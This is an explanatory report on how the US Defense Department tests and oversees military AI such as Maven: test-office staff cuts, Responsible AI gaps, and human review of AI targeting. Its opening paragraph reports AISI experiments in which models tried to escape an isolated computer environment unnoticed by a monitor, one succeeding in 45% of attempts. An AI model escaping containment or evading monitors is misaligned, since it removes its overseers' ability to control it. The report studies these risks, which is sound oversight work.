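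Automatic monitors can check every output, but AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. In one of AISI's experiments, models tried to break out of an isolated computer environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. The result matters most for AI agents that can act on their own, such as those planned for Agent Network. A tool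 that only writes summaries is more likely to fail by writing something plausible but false, which a monitor can catch only if it has the source documents to compare.

All of these methods need staff, computers and secure access to data. Kane and Chaudhry want the department to build that capacity, which they say has not grown with the number of suppliers. A central team could avoid much duplicated work by testing common tasks once for all commands, but it would miss faults caused by one headquarters' own prompts and databases. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so part of any new money would have to go to research on testing as well as to hiring testers.

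## The offices that check, and their staff

The department would need more testers to test frontier models as often as they change, but it has had fewer since 2025. One order cut most of the operational test office's civilian posts, and the division that runs the Responsible AI programme has also been short of staff.

Congress created the operational test office after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office reviews the design of each test a service plans, checks that the service carried it out correctly and judges whether the data support the results, according to its former chief scientist, Greg Zacharias, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. If the Army planned to test a launcher detector only on clear summer images, the office could object before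 the test began and tell Congress if the Army went ahead.

### The order of May 2025

Hegseth ordered the reorganization on 27 May 2025. He limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, and gave it seven days to end its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of new systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He expected to save $300 million a year.

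The staff cuts don't seem to account for all of that money. At a generous $250,000 each, the 96 civilian posts the office lost would cost $24 million a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the number of contract staff at 100 to 200, and even 200 at $500,000 each would add only $100 million. Either the rest would come from other things the contracts paid for, such as research or data systems, or the estimate was too high. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter in August 2026 in which members of both armed services committees asked who had produced the figure. They also asked for the analysis behind the order, which the department had still not given them after more than a year.

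Some people who knew the office thought it had grown too large. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, valued its work but called it burdensome, and said that "scaling it back might make some sense". Zacharias predicted that the smaller office would "unquestionably fail", and said that the office performed many functions that nobody had written down. One was teaching the services new ways of testing, for which they lacked the staff.

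That function matters more for AI than for trucks, because methods for testing language models are still immature. Military Times reported that the reorganization also abolished the directorate responsible for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. In December 2024, the office had promised to extend its AI test manual to generative AI. The loss of that directorate may be one reason no update has appeared.

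Hegseth defended the wider policy in a November 2025 speech, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance of buying something that is flawed or a waste of money, and operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die, for instance because they lack equipment. The trade makes sense when a flawed system is better than none and its users know about the flaw. If they don't know, buying it quickly can increase both risks, because a targeting tool with a hidden fault endangers the operation that relies on it.

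### How large the cut was

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, is the main audit of the reorganization. GAO reported a cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. Press reports from 2025 described a smaller cut, from about 94 staff to 46, but the counts cover different groups of people.

| Who is counted | Before the order | Under the order | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
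| Authorized civilian posts (GAO) | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Filled civilian posts (Breaking Defense) | 106 | Not given | Not given |
| Civilian posts in GAO's breakdown by unit | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Civilian and military staff (Air & Space Forces Magazine) | About 94 | 46 | Not given |

The figures for the period after the order agree, because the 46 people are the 30 civilians, the 15 military staff and the senior executive. The earlier figures conflict. Vacancies explain the difference between 126 and 106, but 106 civilians is more than the 94 people that reporters counted in total. GAO's breakdown uses the office's new structure, so it may omit posts from the directorates that the order abolished, but this is a guess. Depending on the measure, the office lost about three-quarters of its authorized civilian posts or about half of the people reported to be working there.

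The office has since regained some posts. It had 45 civilian posts in January 2026, still 64% below the original 126. The department sent out six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, and a temporary spending law then paused layoffs across the government.

Staffing has recovered more for some kinds of testing than for others. GAO found that in January the cyber assessment unit had nine of its original ten posts, the naval unit eight of 15, the air unit six of 14, and the unit for land and expeditionary warfare five of 19. Cyber testers are useful for any AI system on a military network, since an intruder could corrupt its data. But testing whether an intruder can get into Maven doesn't show whether a tired analyst will reject a false target.

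The remaining staff are also less senior. The deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top level of the civil service, and ranked roughly with two-star generals. Hegseth's order removed their posts, and lower-ranking staff took on their work on top of assessing programmes. GAO found that the deputies' rank had helped persuade the services to take the office's views seriously. A general who wants to field a system quickly can more easily ignore a junior official.

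When the contractors left and work under the contract stopped, the office's staff lost access to the department's raw test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organization, manages these data. Some staff were trying at the time to take over programmes from colleagues who had left. The staff also lost some of their secure rooms for classified work, according to GAO. Classified work is a large part of military AI testing, because much of what Maven does takes place on classified networks.

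### A shorter oversight list

The office oversaw between 237 and 266 programmes in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024. In fiscal 2025 its list fell from 265 programmes to 173, a drop of 35%. The watchdog group POGO counted a drop from 251 to 152, or 39%. The office issues its lists at irregular intervals, so the two counts may use different versions.

Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or merged, and others because the department had cancelled them or the office had decided they no longer needed oversight. Without a number for each reason, outsiders cannot tell how much real oversight disappeared. But programmes finish testing or end every year, and in earlier years new ones had largely replaced them. The sudden drop in the number of programmes in the year of the layoffs suggests that the office was also shortening the list to fit its smaller staff.

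The workload per person probably rose even though there were fewer programmes. The earlier list had about 2.1 programmes for each of the 126 authorized civilian posts. With 173 programmes and 45 posts, there are 3.8 per post, an increase of more than 80%. If the earlier number of posts is taken as the 89 in GAO's breakdown, the increase is about 30%. Both calculations are rough because they include administrative staff and leave out military staff and contractors. Returning to 2.1 programmes per post with 45 posts would mean cutting the list again, to about 95 programmes.

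The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, including some in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare. They have an interest in asking for more colleagues, but the staffing figures support their account.

Coverage is lowest in middle-tier acquisition, a fast route that some testers suspect the services of using to avoid tests. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes. By February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110, or about 14%. The law does not require the office to oversee middle-tier programmes, and GAO suggested that Congress consider adding that requirement. Without an equivalent figure from before the reorganization, it is unclear how much of the gap the layoffs caused.

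When a programme leaves the list, the service can still test it, but the operational test office no longer has to analyse the data independently. The service also no longer needs the office's permission for an exception to the AI test manual.

GAO concluded that troops now face a greater risk of receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Military Times notes that GAO did not identify a case in which this had happened, but this is only slightly reassuring, because an office that examines fewer systems will also document fewer faults. Even when fully staffed, the office did not catch everything in time. It was much larger when problems emerged with the Remote Viewing System, the cameras and displays that the crew of the Air Force's KC-46 tanker use for refuelling, yet the system still needed a substantial redesign. The office can report a fault and warn Congress, but it cannot make a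 service fix it.

### Whether Maven and GenAI.mil are on the list

The operational test office controls only part of the list, which it publishes jointly with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Oversight List*. The list marks each programme for oversight of its developmental, operational or live-fire tests. Live-fire tests examine how much damage a weapon does and how well a vehicle or aircraft survives attack. The under secretary, Emil Michael, is also in charge of speeding up AI adoption and removing barriers to it.

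Neither Maven nor GenAI.mil appears by name in an extract of the list from February 2026, although related command systems do. This suggests, but does not prove, that neither platform was then under formal oversight. Maven could be part of another programme's entry or on a classified list. Feinberg did not order the Maven Smart System to be made a formal programme until March, and an office that organises its work around acquisition programmes could easily have overlooked it before then. Maven may have been added since.

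Somebody could have tested both platforms even if neither was on the full list. The 18th Airborne Corps used its exercises as operational tests of Maven, and the department spent months testing ChatGPT's security before adding it to GenAI.mil. But without a listing, no independent office would have had to approve those tests or report their results to Congress. Being on the list would not prove that the testing was good, especially if the responsible official had twice as many programmes as before.

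Congress can ask the office to add a system to its oversight list. At a Senate hearing, Warren asked Amy Henninger, the nominee to lead the office, whether she would continue to honour such requests. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*, Henninger promised to review every suggestion but did not clearly commit to accepting them all. A director needs some freedom to refuse, since 45 civilians cannot oversee every system that members of Congress might suggest. But the case for independent oversight is much stronger for Maven than for most systems, because Maven has more than 100,000 users and a role in a major war.

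### Reports that became harder to find

Outsiders could once follow much of this work online. In early July 2026, the *Publications* page of the operational test office (DOT&E) still linked to every annual report since 2000, a public oversight list dated 14 May, and a weekly version of the list for people with a military access card. By August, DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026) page linked only to the version that requires a card.

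The office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports on 30 July. The department called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". The reports were unclassified, and officials had reviewed them before publication, although adversaries do read such reports and a detailed account of a weapon's weaknesses could help them. POGO found that many of the reports were still on the department's website on 17 August for anyone who knew the address, so removing the links inconvenienced the public more than it would have a foreign intelligence service.

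POGO argues that the removal appears to break two laws. One requires an unclassified annual report that can be distributed without restriction, and the other requires the department to publish on a public website the reports it must send to Congress. A file that remains online without a link may technically comply with the second law, but few people would find it. POGO has since posted copies of the old reports on its own site, but that doesn't solve the problem for future ones.

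The loss would be serious because much of the office's power comes from publicity. William LaPlante, who ran acquisition under President Biden, said that the press covers the annual report and Congress pays attention to it. A service that expects its failed test to be made public has a reason to fix the fault before the report comes out.

### Section 904 and the department's replies

Congress responded to the cuts with section 904 of the annual defence act of December 2025, which requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the director of the operational test office to carry out the office's legal duties. The section also covers contracts with federally funded research centres, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth in August said GAO's audit showed the department was failing to meet these requirements.

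That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the audit. GAO examined the office's structure and its ability to oversee programmes, not whether a particular budget request was sufficient. Section 904 sets no minimum number of staff, and the Secretary decides how much to request. Hegseth could therefore argue that a small office is sufficient by counting only the duties the law spells out. Congress could avoid that argument by setting a minimum or naming the kinds of programme the office must oversee.

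A separate spending law gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganization had affected testing, but it had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times. In June the office was still analysing its workforce and workload to determine how many staff it needed, a process that began about a year after the department made the cuts.

The department has publicly defended the cuts only in general terms. When it announced them, it said that they removed duplication and returned the office to the role Congress had intended. In March 2026 Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office had continued "to ensure adequate testing" during the year. But the office worked at full strength for nearly eight months of that fiscal year, so the statement is not good evidence about what the smaller office can do. GAO did find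 that the changes had streamlined some processes.

### Whether the services' own testers can fill the gap

The department's strongest argument is that the services already have testers. It said in a May 2025 statement that the reorganization "empowers the Services and Combatant Commands with greater trust". The argument has some force, since the services' test agencies ran the tests before the cuts and still do. The Air Force's agency does most of that service's operational testing. These testers know the equipment and its users well, and a second review in Washington takes time.

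The services have a conflict of interest because they also want the systems they test. LaPlante doubted that the Air Force's agency would have "the clout" to get a serious fault fixed, and said that programme managers and builders may not say whether a test was done properly. LaPlante and most of the other critics had worked in or with the operational test office, so they may overrate it. But the incentive they describe is real, because an officer who reports that a favoured system does not work may be telling the people who decide on that officer's next job.

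The services may also have too few testers to take on more work. In their August letter, the lawmakers asked how the department had accounted for cuts to the services' own test capabilities, but gave no figures for those cuts. Test agencies join the developer's work on software programmes only "as resources allow", so a shortage of testers can reduce the agencies' role without anyone breaking a rule.

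The test policies also have not improved much since GAO criticized them in December 2025. Eight months later, the department and the services had not carried out any of GAO's 13 recommendations, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Rewriting policy takes time, but the department wants faster testing and had good reason to start with these recommendations, because testing early and often can save time as well as catch faults.

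The argument is weaker for Maven than for a new tank, because Maven belongs to no single service. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that the CDAO oversees Maven. The CDAO is also responsible for promoting AI. It can ask a service's agency to test Maven for a particular use, and may have done so. But the Army's testers have little reason to examine how a naval headquarters uses the software, and the commands that depend on it are busy with a war or a crisis.

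Service testers can reasonably replace an independent check on a modest system that one service buys and uses, provided they have enough staff and someone outside the service sees their results. They are a poor substitute when senior leaders want every command to adopt the platform being tested.

### The Responsible AI programme

Responsible AI is meant to cover even systems that never appear on the oversight list. It applies to AI systems from design to use, and to office software as well as weapons. The CDAO sets the policy and offers tools and training, while the services and agencies do most of the work of applying it to their own systems.

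By April 2026, almost four years into the 2022 plan, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). This count does not show how much safer any system has become. One of the first tasks completed was appointing a Responsible AI lead in each organization, which is useful but much easier than building a way to monitor a model in a war.

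The Responsible AI Division is the central team that supports this work. The department authorized ten posts for it in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that the office was unlikely to fill the other seven while it restructured after moving under Michael. The same reorganization may, however, have helped the CDAO deliver tools faster, as Andrew Mapes told Federal News Network.

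Officials counted 378 uses of AI in February, and the real total was probably higher because they were still collecting information. The department leaves the checking to each organization and does not expect the three staff to review every use. If they tried to do so in a year, they would have about two working days for each. But the organizations need a central team for advice and shared tools. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps told GAO it could not use the Responsible AI tools in its classified environment. Much of the AI that helps to choose targets runs in such environments. The Air Force said it was hindered because companies did not disclose enough about the data and algorithms in their models.

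The division also has two aims that can conflict. CDAO officials told GAO that its task was to speed adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while also streamlining policy and regulatory barriers. Good testing can speed adoption, because users take up a tool more readily when they know how often it fails. But the aims conflict when a test shows that a popular tool is unreliable, and a team of three inside an office judged on speed is not well placed to insist on a delay.

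### A council without meetings

The Responsible AI Working Council, set up in 2021, brings together the people who lead this work across the department. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said other work had taken priority, including their generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. During that time, the organizations that would have to use the toolkit had no regular meeting at which to discuss their problems.

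Four organizations told GAO that during the gap they ran into difficulties the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan. The Air Force was designing its own system of oversight and struggled to find out what others had done. The difficulties were delays and duplicated effort, and GAO did not link any of them to a faulty system in use.

The pause began under the Biden administration, more than a year before Hegseth's AI strategy, so the push for speed cannot have caused it. The department's inspector general (DoD OIG) had already found problems with the CDAO in November 2024. DoD OIG wrote in a press release that the CDAO was late in producing both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy. The delay left others unsure of the CDAO's responsibilities and caused confusion between it and the department's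 chief information officer. DoD OIG recorded that, when the report came out, the CDAO had completed one of the two recommendations and agreed to act on the other.

Oversight of AI was therefore already weak and behind schedule before 2025. Under the newer strategy, the oversight system must handle far more AI in less time.

GAO recommended in October 2026 that the CDAO give the council a charter setting out its responsibilities and how often it meets. The Department of Defense had already directed the council in its 2022 plan to adopt a charter, with the CDAO's approval, but four years later the department still had not written one. Although a charter would not make the council powerful or ensure that people attend its meetings, it would take very little effort to write.

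### What ten organizations told GAO

To see how the policy worked in practice, GAO surveyed ten services, agencies and commands between June and August 2025 and asked each about one use of AI. The examples included software that recognizes targets automatically and AI agents. The answers, as EconoTimes summarizes them, were mixed:

- Seven said that they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
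- Six had identified the operational risks, and four had not.
- Four said that none of the system's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, the six areas into which it divides the programme.

Nine of the ten organizations had set up bodies to oversee AI, or had started to. This is progress, though creating a committee is easier than finding out whether a model's errors are increasing. The four organizations without matching requirements may still have tested their systems thoroughly, because a contract can require accuracy without mentioning Responsible AI. It is more worrying that four had not identified the operational risks, because a tester who does not know how a system could cause harm has little idea what to look for.

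GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The organizations also described their own systems, so their answers may be too favourable. Because the survey ended five months before Hegseth's strategy, it cannot show whether the strategy has made these checks better or worse. It is best used as a baseline, if GAO repeats it.

### Recommendations that stay open

GAO's second recommendation in October was that the department address the staffing needs of the Responsible AI Division. The department agreed to both recommendations in an email. In an earlier report on the AI workforce, GAO advised the CDAO to set a timeline for defining and identifying the people who do AI work, and the department partly agreed. In August 2024 it planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information.

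The department will struggle to say how many testers it lacks, or where to send them, until it knows who its AI workers are. GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out the earlier recommendations on the workforce and collaboration. An order from Congress would have more force than another recommendation that the department accepts, but the department also missed the legal deadline for the report on the test office.

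In another report, on how federal agencies buy AI, GAO found a gap that would be easy to close. Officials at four agencies, including the Department of Defense, said they were not prepared to collect lessons from their AI purchases because their policies did not require it. As a result, GAO wrote, agencies miss chances to share good practice, for example on contract terms for testing. The department now buys frontier models from eight companies. If one command negotiates the right to test each update before it goes live, no rule requires it to share that clause with other commands.

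The inspector general returned to the subject in 2026 with an evaluation of how the department had integrated Maven. The evaluation is classified, so the public cannot learn whether it examined the accuracy of Maven's outputs or only how commands adopted the software. Some secrecy is justified because an enemy could exploit a list of what Maven fails to detect. An unclassified summary could still disclose whether anyone had measured Maven's errors and whether the inspector general had recommended changes.

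## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

When a system reaches a headquarters after little independent testing, the people who use it have to catch more of its mistakes. The department's main safeguard for decision support is that a person makes the decision, but that person's approval protects people only if they would notice a wrong target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. They spoke months after a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

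### What the reviewer sees

Maven's map also shows civilian populations, according to CSIS, so a reviewer can see, without opening another program, that a suspected launcher is next to an apartment building. But the recommendation and most of the evidence for checking it come through the same platform. An analyst who doubts a label can look at the underlying image, though separate confirmation, such as another drone flight, may take longer than the headquarters wants to wait.

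Reviewers also can't weigh options they never see. War on the Rocks (2026), a national security publication, distinguishes this problem from ordinary over-reliance, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. If the software has already filtered out the alternatives, the commander may not realize there was a choice. Thinking harder about the remaining target would not help, so someone would have to look through what the software discarded.

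Less is public about what happens when a reviewer disagrees with the system. An analyst can reject a label, and targeting staff can dismiss a candidate target. But neither the department nor Palantir appears to have explained whether anyone records the reason, whether a colleague can reinstate the target, or whether the developers learn of the rejection. War on the Rocks argues that doctrine, command climate and how officers are evaluated determine whether a force treats judgement as a duty or an obstacle. If a headquarters counts targets per hour, an analyst who rightly asks for another drone flight looks slow.

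### How long a review could last

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One person reviewing every target without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each, and twenty people dividing the work would have had about 29 minutes for each.

The table repeats the calculation for two other rates. The highest comes from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. Citing the book, the Ukrainian news site Hvylya reports that AI raised the possible number of targets from 100 to 5,000 a day.

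| Rate | Time per target, one reviewer | Time per target, 20 reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 13,000 in 38 days | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 5.8 minutes |

Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes 40 people on 12-hour shifts. Extra analysts also don't help with a step that only one person is allowed to do. If a single commander had to approve all 1,000 strikes, he or she would still have an average of 86 seconds for each.

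Reviewers also spend time on the candidates they reject. Only 8.7% of alerts from the launcher detector described earlier were real, so staff would have to check about 11,500 alerts to find 1,000 launchers. To finish in 24 hours, twenty reviewers working without a break could spend about two and a half minutes on each alert.

However, planners probably chose and reviewed many of the first day's targets before the war began, so the actual reviews could have been much longer than any of these figures. Staff would have had less time to review targets they found at short notice later in the campaign.

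Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", which, taken literally, leaves almost no time for a person to check anything. But Stanley also said that the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours, and some of the time saved comes from moving data faster. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force officer, cites a general who said AI had cut the time for intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Getting intelligence to a crew sooner makes the crew safer and doesn't shorten anyone's review.

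The number of strikes and days in the Iran campaign is public, but the department has not published how many reviewers there were, how long they spent, how many candidates they rejected or how many targets software proposed first. At a Senate hearing, Mark Kelly asked whether AI was assisting with targeting decisions in the war. Major General Steven Marks offered a classified briefing instead, according to the transcript from Kelly's office, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that even senior members of Congress lacked the answer.

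The best-known figure for review time comes from Gaza. Reports quoted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026) said Israeli operators approved suggestions from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably incorrect. So calculating review time from staffing levels can show when careful review would be impossible, but not how carefully anyone reviewed a real target.

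### Too much trust and too little

Experiments give some idea of how reviewers behave, though none reproduces a wartime headquarters. Researchers look for two opposite errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and algorithm aversion is undue distrust of that output.

The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong.

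People with the least background in AI switched their answers after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. The differences are modest, and these are not error rates, because switching was often correct. Still, the department gave tens of thousands of people Maven accounts within months, and many of them may know a little about AI and trust it too much.

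Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex and other differences. The raw figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also count rounds in which the AI was right.

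The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which it classes as algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates the problem. The number of rounds in the count is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people who already had the right answer and no reason to switch.

Both studies may understate automation bias in real work. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas Maven's yellow box is on the screen from the start. The AI was also wrong about half the time, and a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software, presumably because they stop checking. The cadet study also could not measure errors of omission, which the Modern War Institute at West Point describes as failing to act because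 the system made no recommendation. An analyst makes this kind of error by never looking for a launcher that Maven has not boxed.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much stronger over-reliance in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They showed 135 people a rapid series of eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, then showed one image again without its mark. Participants had to remember the mark and, after hearing a humanlike robot's opinion, decide whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's advice was random.

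In an experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, people changed their identification 58% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72% of trials, but after a disagreement only 54% of their final answers were right, little better than chance. Those who changed their answers had started out less confident than those who kept them. The task was not designed to copy military procedure, and it is more useful as evidence of how people behave when they are unsure and have no means of checking.

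"Black Box Warfare", a study whose abstract appears on Schneier on Security, gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a more realistic task, using a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the study's researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that these participants, by contrast, approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was largest when the expected collateral damage was high, and the team found no evidence of automation bias.

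This is the best evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests. But reviewers who approve fewer strikes don't necessarily catch more errors, because they can reject good targets and still let bad ones through. People may also take more care in a study than they would over the two-hundredth target of a shift. Some may ignore the software. After a simulation study of lethal force, the Australian Army Research Centre warned against assuming that people always give some weight to such a tool's data.

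The results may conflict because people defer to the system most when they can't check its answers. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image, while the cadets in the easier rounds could compare the aircraft with a guide. The studies can't prove this because they differ in too many other ways, including the use of a humanlike robot and the participants' training.

None of these experiments tested advice written by a language model, which is what Maven's newer tools provide. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that developers optimize many language models for user engagement, which can encourage deference, and that current model tests reveal little about how people use them under stress. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, sees little reason to think that people who double-check the output of such models can catch every mistake. These arguments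 don't rest on measurements, but they are plausible because written advice is harder to check than a label on an image.

### What explanations, confidence and training change

In the Israeli study, giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and AI sources. That is an improvement if the system deserves more trust than soldiers give it, but a convincing explanation could make matters worse if the target is wrong. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI. The most effective designs made users think critically about the output and verify it independently.

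Confidence in a system can also come from what people hear about its testing. Horowitz and Kahn told some participants that the AI had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that it was still being tested. The stronger claim raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points among the general public. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told the stronger claim about their adviser, whether human or AI.

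Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and officers should rely more on equipment that has passed its tests. In the experiment, however, the claim of testing did not predict accuracy, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random. How safely officers can rely on such claims depends on the testing behind them. If the department waives a test and nobody tells the headquarters, the habit of trusting tested equipment can lead its staff to rely on the wrong tool.

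A 95% confidence score for a target helps a reviewer only if about 95 in 100 targets with that score turn out to be correct under the conditions of the current war. Camouflage or bad weather can make the system less accurate without lowering the score.

The study can't establish whether West Point's training explains why the cadets did better. The cadets were also more accurate than the public in practice rounds (77% against 52%), and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. Once the researchers accounted for the other differences, measured background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets' advantage may have come from their general military education or simply from who applies to West Point.

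Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration that calls for training military users to reduce automation bias. Training on GenAI.mil has fallen far behind the number of users, and Stanley's statement included no training figure for Maven. Useful training would probably include wrong recommendations that look right, so that staff can practice rejecting them and instructors can see who succeeds.

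### When the reviewer and the machine share an error

Suppose that 5% of the targets a system proposes are wrong, and that a reviewer fails to notice 10% of the wrong ones. If the two failures are independent, the share of proposals that are wrong and still get approval is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

or 5 in every 1,000. Now suppose the system labels a building as a barracks because of an old database entry, and the reviewer checks the label against the same database. The reviewer will approve it however careful they are.

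Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *m* the share of visible errors that the reviewer misses, and *s* the share of the system's errors that come from data the reviewer also relies on. If the reviewer misses all of those shared errors, then

wrong targets approved = *e* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*)

The table uses the same 5% and 10% figures. The last column adds a second reviewer who works from the same data and independently misses 10% of the errors visible in it.

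| Share of errors from shared data | Wrong approvals per 1,000 proposals, one reviewer | Wrong approvals per 1,000 proposals, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 14 | 10 |
| 60% | 32 | 30 |
| All | 50 | 50 |

A second reviewer removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors when errors are independent, but reduces wrong approvals only from 32 to 30 when 60% of errors are shared. Even with one reviewer, a separate source that exposed half of the shared errors would reduce wrong approvals to 17. Nobody has published Maven's actual proportion of shared errors (*s*), so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of Maven's errors.

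Reviewers may also mistake two intelligence reports for independent evidence when the same software summarized both. They can also learn the machine's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes three experiments in which people who had used a biased AI assistant kept making its errors after they lost access to it. An analyst who has worked with a flawed detector for months may therefore be worse at catching its errors than a newcomer.

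A House bill introduced in July 2026 would address part of this problem. For five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill's effect would depend largely on how the department interpreted "non-AI source". A satellite photograph might count, but checking the same photograph that the model misread would add little. Requiring separately collected evidence would protect people better, but it would take a lot of work at 1,000 targets a day, and some fleeting targets would escape.

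Even perfect checks of individual targets don't settle whether to strike the whole list. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says leaders conflated the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Shereshevsky worries about restraint, since a human process might find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system 50 in a day. Each target could pass review without anyone having decided that striking all of them was wise.

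### The case for the machine

People working without AI also make mistakes. Stanley recalled analysts who spent 16-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies, and told Congress that advanced AI can sift large datasets faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone. The statement included no error rates, but an analyst in the fifteenth hour of such a day would very likely miss something. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can.

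Operators can also cause deaths by rejecting a system's correct output. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The opposite happened in 2003, when failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the operators' established practice had been to favour the automated settings.

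Software can provide a second check for protected sites near a target. Suppose a tired analyst misses one in five sites and a program misses one in ten. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one in 50. The program doesn't get tired, but adding it helps less if the analyst and the program rely on the same list of sites. Asking the analyst to record a judgement before seeing the program's would make the two checks more independent.

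Faster software could also give reviewers more time, because they would spend less of it collecting data. A commander can use the time saved for checking or for more strikes. CSIS describes the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which suggests that much of the time saved went to more strikes.

### A comparison that would settle it

The dispute is about whether people with the software make fewer serious errors than similar people without it. An exercise could answer that. Organizers would prepare target files whose true contents they know, plant some wrong targets among them, and randomly assign staff to work unaided, with the software, or with the software and a separate source of evidence. All three groups would work wartime shifts and have the same time per target. Some planted errors should come from outdated shared data, because ordinary review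 is least likely to catch those.

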